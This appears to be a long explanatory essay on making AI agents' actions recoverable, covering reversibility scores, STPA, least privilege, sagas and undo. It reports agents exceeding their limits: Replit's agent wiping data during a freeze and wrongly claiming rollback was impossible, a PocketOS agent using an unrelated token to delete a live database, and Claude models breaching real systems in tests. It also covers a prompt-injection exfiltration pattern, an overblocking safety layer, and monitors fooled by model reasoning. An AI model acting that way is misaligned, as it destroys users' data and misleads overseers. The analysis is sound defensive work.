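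Reviewers can apparently agree on which actions are harmless and which cannot be undone, but designers should be most suspicious of the label "restorable". Many of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. People forget these conditions when they see an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi also found an exception to one of the R1 labels in their recovery experiments. Before putting a tool in R1, a firm should restore something with it.

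The review also found that the AI had mistakenly recommended R0 for a browser tool that searches a page, and had missed an option that makes the tool write a file. An AI can speed up the listing, but someone still has to read what each option does.

### Ratios and scores

*Revisable by Design*, published in April 2026, classes actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. It uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file, which is narrower than the protocol's "safe to repeat". The paper has no class equivalent to R3, so a designer has to decide whether a recovery that needs other people is acceptable.

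*Revisable by Design* also condenses a whole set of tools into one number, the reversibility ratio:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

Only two of the car-rental agent's eight tools, `search_cars` and `edit_note`, always qualify, so its ratio is 0.25. If the firm restricted `export_records` to its own archive, the ratio would rise to 0.375.

The ratio is meant to predict how well an agent can cope when its user changes their mind halfway through a task. If the new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done, a reversible action takes only the effort of reversing it. A compensable action involves some loss that even a more capable model cannot avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to follow the new instructions in full. This follows from the definitions, and it means that better tools can help with this problem in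 a way that a better model cannot.

The ratio is a crude measure of risk. *Revisable by Design* infers that in a run of n steps, an average of at least (1 − ρ) × n will have unavoidable costs. That would follow if the agent used every tool equally often, but a rental agent might search for cars a thousand times for each car it immobilises. The ratio also gives emailing a receipt the same weight as stranding a driver. It is best suited to comparing two versions of the same agent.

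In the paper's experiment, which had 1,008 simulated runs of tasks such as planning an event, the user changed the instructions after the agent had done something that conflicted with them. One method used correct labels to find the earliest conflicting action that the agent could not simply reverse, and went back only that far. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting from scratch scored 3.17, a negligible difference, and discarded 11.4 steps per run. But the tools were simulated and came already labeled, so the experiment did not test whether people can label real tools correctly.

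*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with a score between 0 and 1. A person first records how the effects of each tool could be reversed and how confident they are in that. An exact reversal gets that confidence as its score. A reversal that works only under some condition gets the same score if the condition holds at that moment and zero otherwise. For a compensation, the score is the confidence multiplied by the share of value that survives. For example, a refund with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. An action that uses up something irreplaceable or reaches outsiders scores zero.

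Before the agent acts, POLAR searches for a series of calls that would reverse the action and scores the series by its weakest step. It blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. Because POLAR checks current records, it could let the rental agent cancel a booking on the quiet Tuesday but block a cancellation on the holiday weekend.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models, none among today's leading ones, as customer-service agents for a simulated airline, shop and phone company. They scored each agent's task completion from 0 to 1. With POLAR, average scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. At the shop, five of the six models did worse, one of them by 0.24.

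The most likely explanation for the losses at the shop is that POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which it counts as reaching outsiders. Customers ask for these, so an agent that refuses them fails at its job. The gains at the airline are hard to attribute to the scoring. In a further test on one model, Kang and colleagues let POLAR count only exact reversals. The airline's tools have no exact reversals, so this version refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better whenever something stops it from acting. None of the tests measured how much harm POLAR prevented.

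The scores also look more precise than they are. The 979 plans that POLAR approved had only four different scores, which came from weights a person had chosen. In a separate analysis, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the share of airline decisions with an acceptable option from 37% to 18%. A five-class scheme makes the same human judgments easier to see. POLAR's advantage is that it names the path back, so an employee can read it and notice if it would not work.

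### What a list of single actions misses

POLAR's weakest-step rule misses harm that a series of steps can do together but that no single step would do alone. For example, a hundred refundable charges in a row score 0.855, the same as one, though together they could leave a customer short of money for the month.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give an example of harm that involves no attacker or faulty tool. An agent that resolves calendar conflicts can list events, change them and send emails. Its user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Reading a calendar, moving a meeting and explaining the change are all things a good assistant does, but together they disclose the user's private medical information.

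The car-rental agent could do more harm with a tool in R1. Suppose a mechanic writes "brakes need checking, do not rent" at the end of a long staff note, and the agent drops that line when it shortens the note. An employee reads the shortened note and rents out the car. The booking system still has the original note, but the customer is already driving the car.

Hu and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects and judged what the agents had done to the project by the end. On average, 21% of runs included harm from a series of steps that each looked harmless, and the rates for individual models ranged from 6% to 38%. These figures leave out runs in which a model failed harmlessly or refused without good reason. Another AI model made some of the judgments. Every task contained a trap, so ordinary work would produce less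 harm, but the average is still too high to treat such harm as rare.

The tasks also show that an action's risk depends on the setting, since resetting a database is routine on a developer's test copy but catastrophic on the live one. In tasks where the project's own files contained the warning, the models caused some kind of harm in 82.5% of runs. A designer may therefore need to classify a tool separately for each system it can act on.

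Some dangerous combinations of tools can be identified from the tool list alone. The Model Context Protocol post cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions in a calendar invitation and send the private data out as instructed. To prevent this, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list.

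Finding combinations that nobody has named yet takes an analysis of the whole system. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, provide a practical manual. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. As Thomas (2020) sets out the method, the analyst works in four steps:

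1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe, and when.
4. Work out what could cause each of them.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a checklist of six ways in which an action can be unsafe, and its authors found language models useful for working through it. Applied to `immobilise_car`, the checklist turns up these cases:

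- Absent: a thief drives off, and the agent does nothing.
- Incorrect: the agent immobilises the wrong car.
- Mistimed: the renter has stopped for a moment on a level crossing.
- In the wrong sequence: the agent acts before checking whether the overdue payment has arrived.
- Prolonged: the renter has paid, but the car still won't start.
- Stopped early: the agent releases a stolen car before the police reach it.

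The table of eight tools only classified `immobilise_car` as R4. The checklist shows what the firm needs to change. The agent should see the payment record and the car's location before it immobilises the car, and payment should release the car automatically. The checklist also covers failures to act, which no list of irreversible actions can include. If the agent never passes on a brake warning, there is no tool call to classify.

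Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents by starting from the people affected. The calendar user values privacy, so the loss to prevent is a leak of private information, which would happen if an email contained it. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so for them a missing email is also a loss. A rule that only blocked emails would protect the user's privacy but leave the other attendees unaware of changes to the meeting. The researchers instead derive two rules that software can check. An email must leave out anything that is private from its recipient, and each change to an event must lead directly to one email for each attendee.

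Doshi and colleagues then built a simplified mathematical model of the agent and had a program try every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent but found none when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. This tested only a model, and the researchers had yet to build the software that would enforce such rules on a working agent. The result also depends on labels that correctly mark which information is private, and on an analyst having thought of the loss beforehand.

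Doshi and colleagues recommend the approach for agents with a narrow job, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that might be asked to do anything. An analyst can examine in detail a calendar agent with three tools. The number of possible sequences of tool calls grows steeply with every tool the firm adds, so removing tools the agent does not need also makes the remaining ones easier to analyse.

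## Limiting what the system can reach

Once a designer knows which of an agent's actions are irreversible, the most reliable protection is to make the agent unable to take them. An instruction such as "never delete customer records" works only as long as the agent obeys it.

What an agent can do depends on which systems it can connect to and which credentials it can find. A credential, such as a password or a token, proves that its holder has permission to do something. A token is a string of characters that one program sends to another with a request. If the token is valid, the receiving program normally carries out the request, no matter who sent it or why. In practice, least privilege means controlling which tokens the agent can get and what each one allows.

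### Five limits and what they cost

A narrow credential is the most basic limit. The car-rental firm could give its agent a token that only allows it to read bookings and edit staff notes. The booking system would reject any other request, even if an attacker had taken over the agent. But narrow tokens take time to set up, and the agent gets stuck whenever a job needs more access, so busy people may give it a token with full access instead. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, offers tokens for a whole account, one team's workspace or a single project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of an incident described below, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's easiest setup process produced a token with more access than the work required.

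A separate test environment, often called staging, is a copy of the system in which mistakes affect no customers. If an agent deletes everything in it, the firm loses only the time it takes to rebuild the copy. But someone has to maintain the copy, and invented test data may lack the unusual cases that break a program in real use. Finished work also reaches customers later because someone has to move it to the live system, often called production. The separation fails if the test environment contains a credential for the live system.

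Caps limit the harm from repeated actions, which is easy to overlook when listing tools one by one. If the rental firm lets its agent charge at most €200 at a time and 20 times an hour, the agent can wrongly charge customers at most €4,000 in an hour. The same cap will also block legitimate charges on a busy holiday weekend, when more than 20 customers need to pay in an hour. Nor does a cap prevent an action that is catastrophic the first time.

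Many agents can do their work without permission to delete. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a version of the database tool Prisma whose makers left out the command for resetting a database. If an agent can't delete, old data piles up, and a person has to handle legitimate requests for erasure. Designers also have to check for other ways to destroy data, because an agent that can overwrite a file can still erase its contents. In one case outside the software industry, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

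Finally, the firm can keep backups in a separate account with a password the agent cannot find. A mistaken deletion then destroys only the work done since the last backup. The firm has to pay for storage, and an employee has to restore the data. But the agent does not need access to the backups to do its job, so this limit is a good one to start with.

### Replit: test and live data in one database

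Replit's AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out on his own project. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. SaaStr says its instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters.

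The agent ran database queries that came back empty, then ran destructive commands that wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Afterwards it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that this was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

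The freeze failed because it was only an instruction that nothing in the software enforced. The more important missing barrier was separation between the preview and live versions of the app, which shared a database without SaaStr realising it. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data.

In response, Replit began separating test and live databases automatically to prevent such an incident "categorically", according to its chief executive, Amjad Masad, quoted in The Stack (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that Replit also promised to enforce code freezes. According to Replit's documentation, test databases have run on different infrastructure from live ones since December 2025.

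### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers were not required to get it.

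Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon said the interruption affected one service in one region, a tool for tracking cloud spending, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

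The Financial Times also reported that another of Amazon's AI tools had caused an outage at AWS in a second incident. Amazon called the report "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on internal Amazon documents about a further "trend of incidents". The documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error have too broad an impact.

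Amazon's explanation of the December outage is compatible with the newspaper's. Kiro chose a destructive plan, and excessive permissions let it carry the plan out. The Decoder suggests that adding safeguards afterwards is hard to reconcile with blaming user error, but a safeguard such as peer review is also a sensible response to human mistakes. If the permissions were at fault, the missing barrier was a separate, narrower set of permissions for the agent.

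Amazon's account does not establish whether using an agent made the mistake more likely. An engineer with the same excess permissions might never have considered deleting the environment, and the permissions would then have done no harm. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and one outage is not enough to determine whether they are.

### PocketOS: a stray token, and backups beside the live data

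PocketOS makes software that many car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its test environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) is the founder's account of how the agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway. Four more steps led from this bad decision to the loss of the database, and a different barrier could have stopped each one.

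| What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. | Keeping the token off any computer the agent could read |
| PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for the whole account. | A token limited to the test environment, or to managing domains |
| Railway deleted the volume as soon as the request arrived. | The 48-hour delay that Railway already applied to deletions from its website |
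| The backups were in the same volume and disappeared with the live data. | Backups in a separate place |

The deletion happened on 24 April. Crane wrote on 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, a Friday, and one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) also gives 24 April. Some published accounts give later dates, up to 27 April, but those are the dates of Crane's post and the news coverage that followed.

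On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and on Monday 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, which some early reports had treated as permanently lost. The restoration was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

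In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion turned out to be R3 (hard to recover) rather than R4 (irreversible). PocketOS could not have known that at the time. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. They may partly be discussing different kinds of limit. Apart from a scheme for outside apps, the tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, such as in one project. Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do, so that one made for managing domains could not delete anything.

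Railway carried out deletions immediately because customers' automated scripts relied on this, and a delay makes them harder to write. But it had a warning in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum where another customer reports losing a volume on 13 April and an employee replies that deletion by this route is immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software and to the backups themselves.

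Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that users on X told Crane he shared the blame for trusting an agent with critical work. The criticism is partly fair, because PocketOS left a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent backup outside Railway. The company had taken some care by confining the agent to a test environment and giving it written rules against destructive commands, but it was a mistake to rely on these barriers because they did not physically prevent anything.

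### Safety tests that were not isolated

AI developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A September assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the partner's test environment online.

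Nobody could be certain of reversing all of the harm. One model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, copied user data and deleted records. Another published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Testers normally switch off a model's security safeguards for such exercises so that they can measure what it can do. This is reasonable only if the isolation holds, so the test depended heavily on one barrier that nobody had checked well enough. The instructions were also based on the false belief that the environment was isolated. They gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, which weakened whatever caution the models had learned in training. Testers could catch this kind of error by checking before every run that nothing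 outside the environment responds to requests from inside it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real, and they tended to dismiss it. Anthropic now says that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. The same caution applies to PocketOS, where the agent listed the rules it had broken and news reports called this a confession. Such a list may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

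Isolation can also fail when it is configured correctly. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Some tests also have no isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an exercise in which testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

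### Why safeguards must fail separately

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases, as in Hendrycks's three-layer example.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password. A fifth of 10% is 2%, so in 2% of cases all three fail at once. In the other 98%, each safeguard still fails about 8.2% of the time for reasons of its own, and the three coincide only rarely. The total is

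0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2%, some twenty times the figure for independent safeguards.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only from 2.05% to 2.00%, while halving the shared cause would lower it to about 1.1%. A designer who already has several safeguards should therefore look for weaknesses those safeguards share instead of adding another.

PocketOS kept its live data and backups on the same volume, so anything that deleted the volume destroyed both. Crane writes that such a copy protects against no failure that matters. This slightly overstates the problem, because the copy can still reverse a bad edit, but it was worthless once the volume was deleted. Railway's disaster backups survived because they were stored elsewhere. The company's written rules and Cursor's own rules also shared a weakness, since both were text and worked only if the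 agent obeyed them.

Copies of data in different regions can still be lost together if one provider controls them all. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's systems, including its copies in more than one region, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) recounts. The data survived in a backup with another company.

A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it watches. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents in its security exercises. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

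### Do alignment techniques share failures?

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. Developers who doubt that any single one is enough often propose combining several. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, asked whether such techniques would fail together. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

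- Developers are unwilling to pay what safety costs, for example in weaker performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Models carry over the lessons of safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

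The table counts the conditions under which Dung and Mai expect each technique to be vulnerable.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly. | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles. | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. | 6 |
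| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results. | 2 |

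Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest techniques to use. All three are vulnerable under the same five conditions, so combining them would add little protection in those cases. Six of the seven techniques may fail if models generalise dangerously from safety training. The exception is Scientist AI, which developers have little commercial reason to build because it would probably be less capable.

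Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since at least one of the two should hold up under every condition except dangerous generalisation. The pair covers more kinds of failure than either technique alone, but under most of those conditions only one of them would hold up, leaving a single layer of protection.

These are two researchers' judgments, not measurements. The counts give likely and unlikely conditions equal weight, and some entries are doubtful. For iterated amplification, the paper's table lists two weaknesses, but its text adds deception and collusion. The broad finding about the techniques that need few extra resources is more reliable, because they all adjust the same kind of model through similar training.

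Dung and Mai left monitoring and other outside controls out of their comparison, but call these controls promising for defence in depth because they work so differently from the techniques compared. Access limits are a good example, since Railway's system would refuse an invalid token whether the model behind the request was honest, deceptive or confused. The protection still depends partly on the model, because a sufficiently capable one might find a flaw in the barrier, as OpenAI's models did.

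### Trusting the guards instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the general case for relying on barriers of this kind. They note that a critical system may have to fail less than once in a billion uses, which testing alone cannot establish. Even showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million consecutive trials without a failure, all representative of real use. Engineers in established industries therefore combine tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network.

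Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should put as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler components, or guards, that engineers can understand and verify. They call this the dependability perspective, in contrast to the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal guardrails. A guard may use some AI of its own if a simpler guard checks it in turn, as long as the chain ends in conventional software. For the car-rental agent, a guard might be a few lines of code that refuse any charge above €200. That code works the same way with every model, and an engineer can read it quickly.

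A guard can stop only what it can recognise. Software can easily compare a charge with a limit, but it needs to understand language to tell whether an email reveals someone's illness. Guards are therefore much stronger against deletions and payments than against disclosures. A guard for a self-driving car also needs AI to detect other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both guards and assurance of the AI itself.

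Guards can also work as designed and still permit an accident. Railway's software checked the agent's token, found it valid and carried out the request. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of accident a system failure, and it is the kind that STPA looks for. They trace many such failures to an analysis that covered the machine and its immediate users but not the wider setting. Railway's wider setting had come to include agents that search a customer's files for tokens.

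In each of the incidents above, an ordinary access control was missing, too broad or wrongly configured, but people could identify those faults and correct them quickly. Replit began separating its databases within days, and Railway closed the gap in its deletion rules within a week. By contrast, when Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned so badly, it could not identify a single root cause in the model's training. In a simulated version of one exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic argues that a model should behave well even when the other layers fail, and it is right to work towards that. Until it succeeds, a designer who needs to rule out a particular deletion has better grounds for relying on an access token without permission to delete than on the model's judgment.

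## Making actions recoverable

An agent with narrow permissions can still take the actions its job requires, and it will sometimes get those wrong. The car-rental agent has to edit bookings, charge cards and write to customers. Its designer can help the firm recover from many mistakes by keeping a copy of whatever the agent changes, delaying when a change becomes final, or preparing a second action that offsets the first.

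### Copies, delays and drafts

The simplest technique is to have a separate program save each file before the agent changes it. Waghmare and Sufi would rely on such a copy only if the firm declares what it saves, how to restore it and how long copies are kept, and the program confirms that the copy exists before the agent acts. In their file tests, the edit did not go ahead if the copy was unavailable.

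Making copies takes time and storage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that saving an agent's own state takes more resources as the agent works with more text, and that storing only what has changed since the last copy is more efficient.

With delayed deletion, the agent's delete tool moves a file to a holding area, and another program erases it after, say, thirty days. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way. Even thirty days is too short if the rental firm looks at its damage photographs only when a customer disputes a bill two months later. Delayed deletion also doesn't help an agent that has to free disk space immediately, because files in the holding area still take up space.

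Saving a copy does not make it possible to recall a sent message, so the designer has to add a safeguard that works before sending. Outgoing emails can wait in an outbox for ten minutes, or until the agent has finished the whole task. Cancelling an email while it waits restores the earlier state exactly, because nobody outside has seen it. This delay suits the rental agent's routine confirmations. A draft also holds the message back, but it has no timer, so nothing goes out until a person or program publishes it. Either method helps only if a person or program checks the message before it goes out.

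*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines these techniques and treats the agent's whole task as one unit. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, messages wait in an outbox, and the software records the sources the agent used for each result. At the end, the software checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards both. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal by itself, and the risk that the summary contains the key is visible only when the steps are checked together.

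The team built 45 test workflows that each led to a forbidden action. An agent without safeguards completed all 45 actions. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Rolling back local changes took a median of about four milliseconds. But the team chose the workflows and adapted the existing defences itself, so Cordon may do less well on other tasks. Once Cordon has released a message, the firm can only try to compensate for it.

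### Sagas and a booking that fails

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, two database researchers, described the standard method of compensation in 1987 and called it the saga. It suits long tasks spread over several systems, where it is impractical to make every change at the same instant. The designer splits the task into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and pairs each step with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If step j fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

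T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose a customer wants to rent a van on Friday for €180. The agent charges the card, emails a confirmation and then marks the van as taken in the fleet system. The third step fails because another branch has just rented out the van.

| Step | Undo | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charge €180 | Refund the charge | The customer's money, perhaps after a few days | The firm has paid a fee, and the customer is short of €180 until the refund arrives. |
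| 2. Email a confirmation | Email a correction | Accurate information, if the customer reads it | The customer may already have hired movers for Friday. |
| 3. Mark the van as taken (fails) | None, if the fleet system changed nothing | Nothing to restore | The agent may not know whether the system changed anything. |

A better order would have avoided most of this. If the agent marks the van as taken first, the same failure leaves nothing to undo. If the van is free but the card payment then fails, the agent can release the van, and the only loss is that another customer may have been turned away during the minute it was held. The email should go last, when no later step can make it false. In general, the designer should put restorable steps first, compensable steps next and irreversible steps last.

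Compensation can also fail. The software blog tianpan.co recommends recording each compensation before taking the corresponding action. Otherwise, a crash just after a charge could leave no record that a refund is due. The refund may also time out, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists failed compensation as a remaining risk of the saga method.

The designer must also decide what happens when nobody has written a compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs every tool call as pending, runs it, and looks up the matching compensations if something goes wrong. If it finds none for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because a deletion tool that someone forgot to pair with a compensation would be treated as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's default, which treats anything unclassified as irreversible,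 is safer.

### When the reply never arrives

The uncertainty in the table's last row is a common problem. A payment tool can charge a customer and then lose its connection before it returns a result, so the agent gets an error. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recover from a lost reply, using 12 tasks that included subscription renewals and wire transfers. Each of its 2,880 pairs consisted of a normal run and a run of the same task with a lost reply. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs, but in those pairs they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. A simple rule of retrying after any error produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of runs.

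The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request so that a server receiving it twice carries out the request only once. Three of the 12 services supported such keys, and on those the agents recovered every time without duplicates. Because most services ignored the keys, recovery across all 12 tasks rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and the confidence interval for this gain extended to zero.

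The main study used two small models, but the retry rule was part of the software around the model, and tests with two commercial models showed a similar gap. A designer probably gains more by choosing a payment service that accepts idempotency keys than by buying a better model. If the service doesn't accept them, the agent should check whether the charge went through before retrying.

### SagaLLM and STRATUS

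*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga to groups of language-model agents. Its design example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with five bookings for flights, hotels and a train. If one booking fails, the software cancels the earlier ones under each supplier's rules, including any fees, and replans the affected part. The software keeps its log outside the models, and separate agents with short contexts check the results.

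They tested planning instead of booking, giving four problems to Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 in March 2025. In one, a family had to prepare a Thanksgiving dinner for 6 pm while collecting relatives, and a flight due at 1 pm was delayed to 4 pm. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30. In another, a traffic accident at 1 pm tripled travel times to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule.

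An agent that loses track of its actions cannot reliably undo them, so these errors are a good reason to keep the record outside the model. But they come from worked examples with older models. Chang and Geng give no success rates, and their tests involved no real bookings or refunds, so the tests provide little evidence that compensation works in practice.

Kang and colleagues included a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations in their tests of POLAR on customer-service tasks. The simplified list raised average task scores in seven of 18 combinations of model and business, but the two strongest models did worse with it at all three businesses. The researchers had not validated it as a faithful copy of SagaLLM.

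STRATUS offers better evidence that undo is useful. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built it to repair faults in cloud computing systems without human help. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo failed repairs. The system scores how bad things are with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If severity afterwards is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent uses a list of the changes to reverse them, most recent first. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS refuses any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

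With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in one benchmark, compared with six for the best rival. The team then removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo was almost useless, because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. In eight problems, however, the artificial fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected component, and a restart might not fix a real fault.

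Chen, Pan and colleagues also prove that severity never ends up above its starting level. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. It also covers only the state before and after each repair. In one of their illustrations, severity rises from 15 to 30 during a bad repair and returns to 15 after the undo. Customers would have had worse service until the undo, which cannot reverse the disruption they had already experienced.

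Undo gives an agent more attempts, but a correct diagnosis still helps. *SREGym* (2026) tested STRATUS with newer models. Repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one, depending on the model and test conditions. In one set of tests, the agent averaged 1.9 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one.

### Rewinding the agent as well as its work

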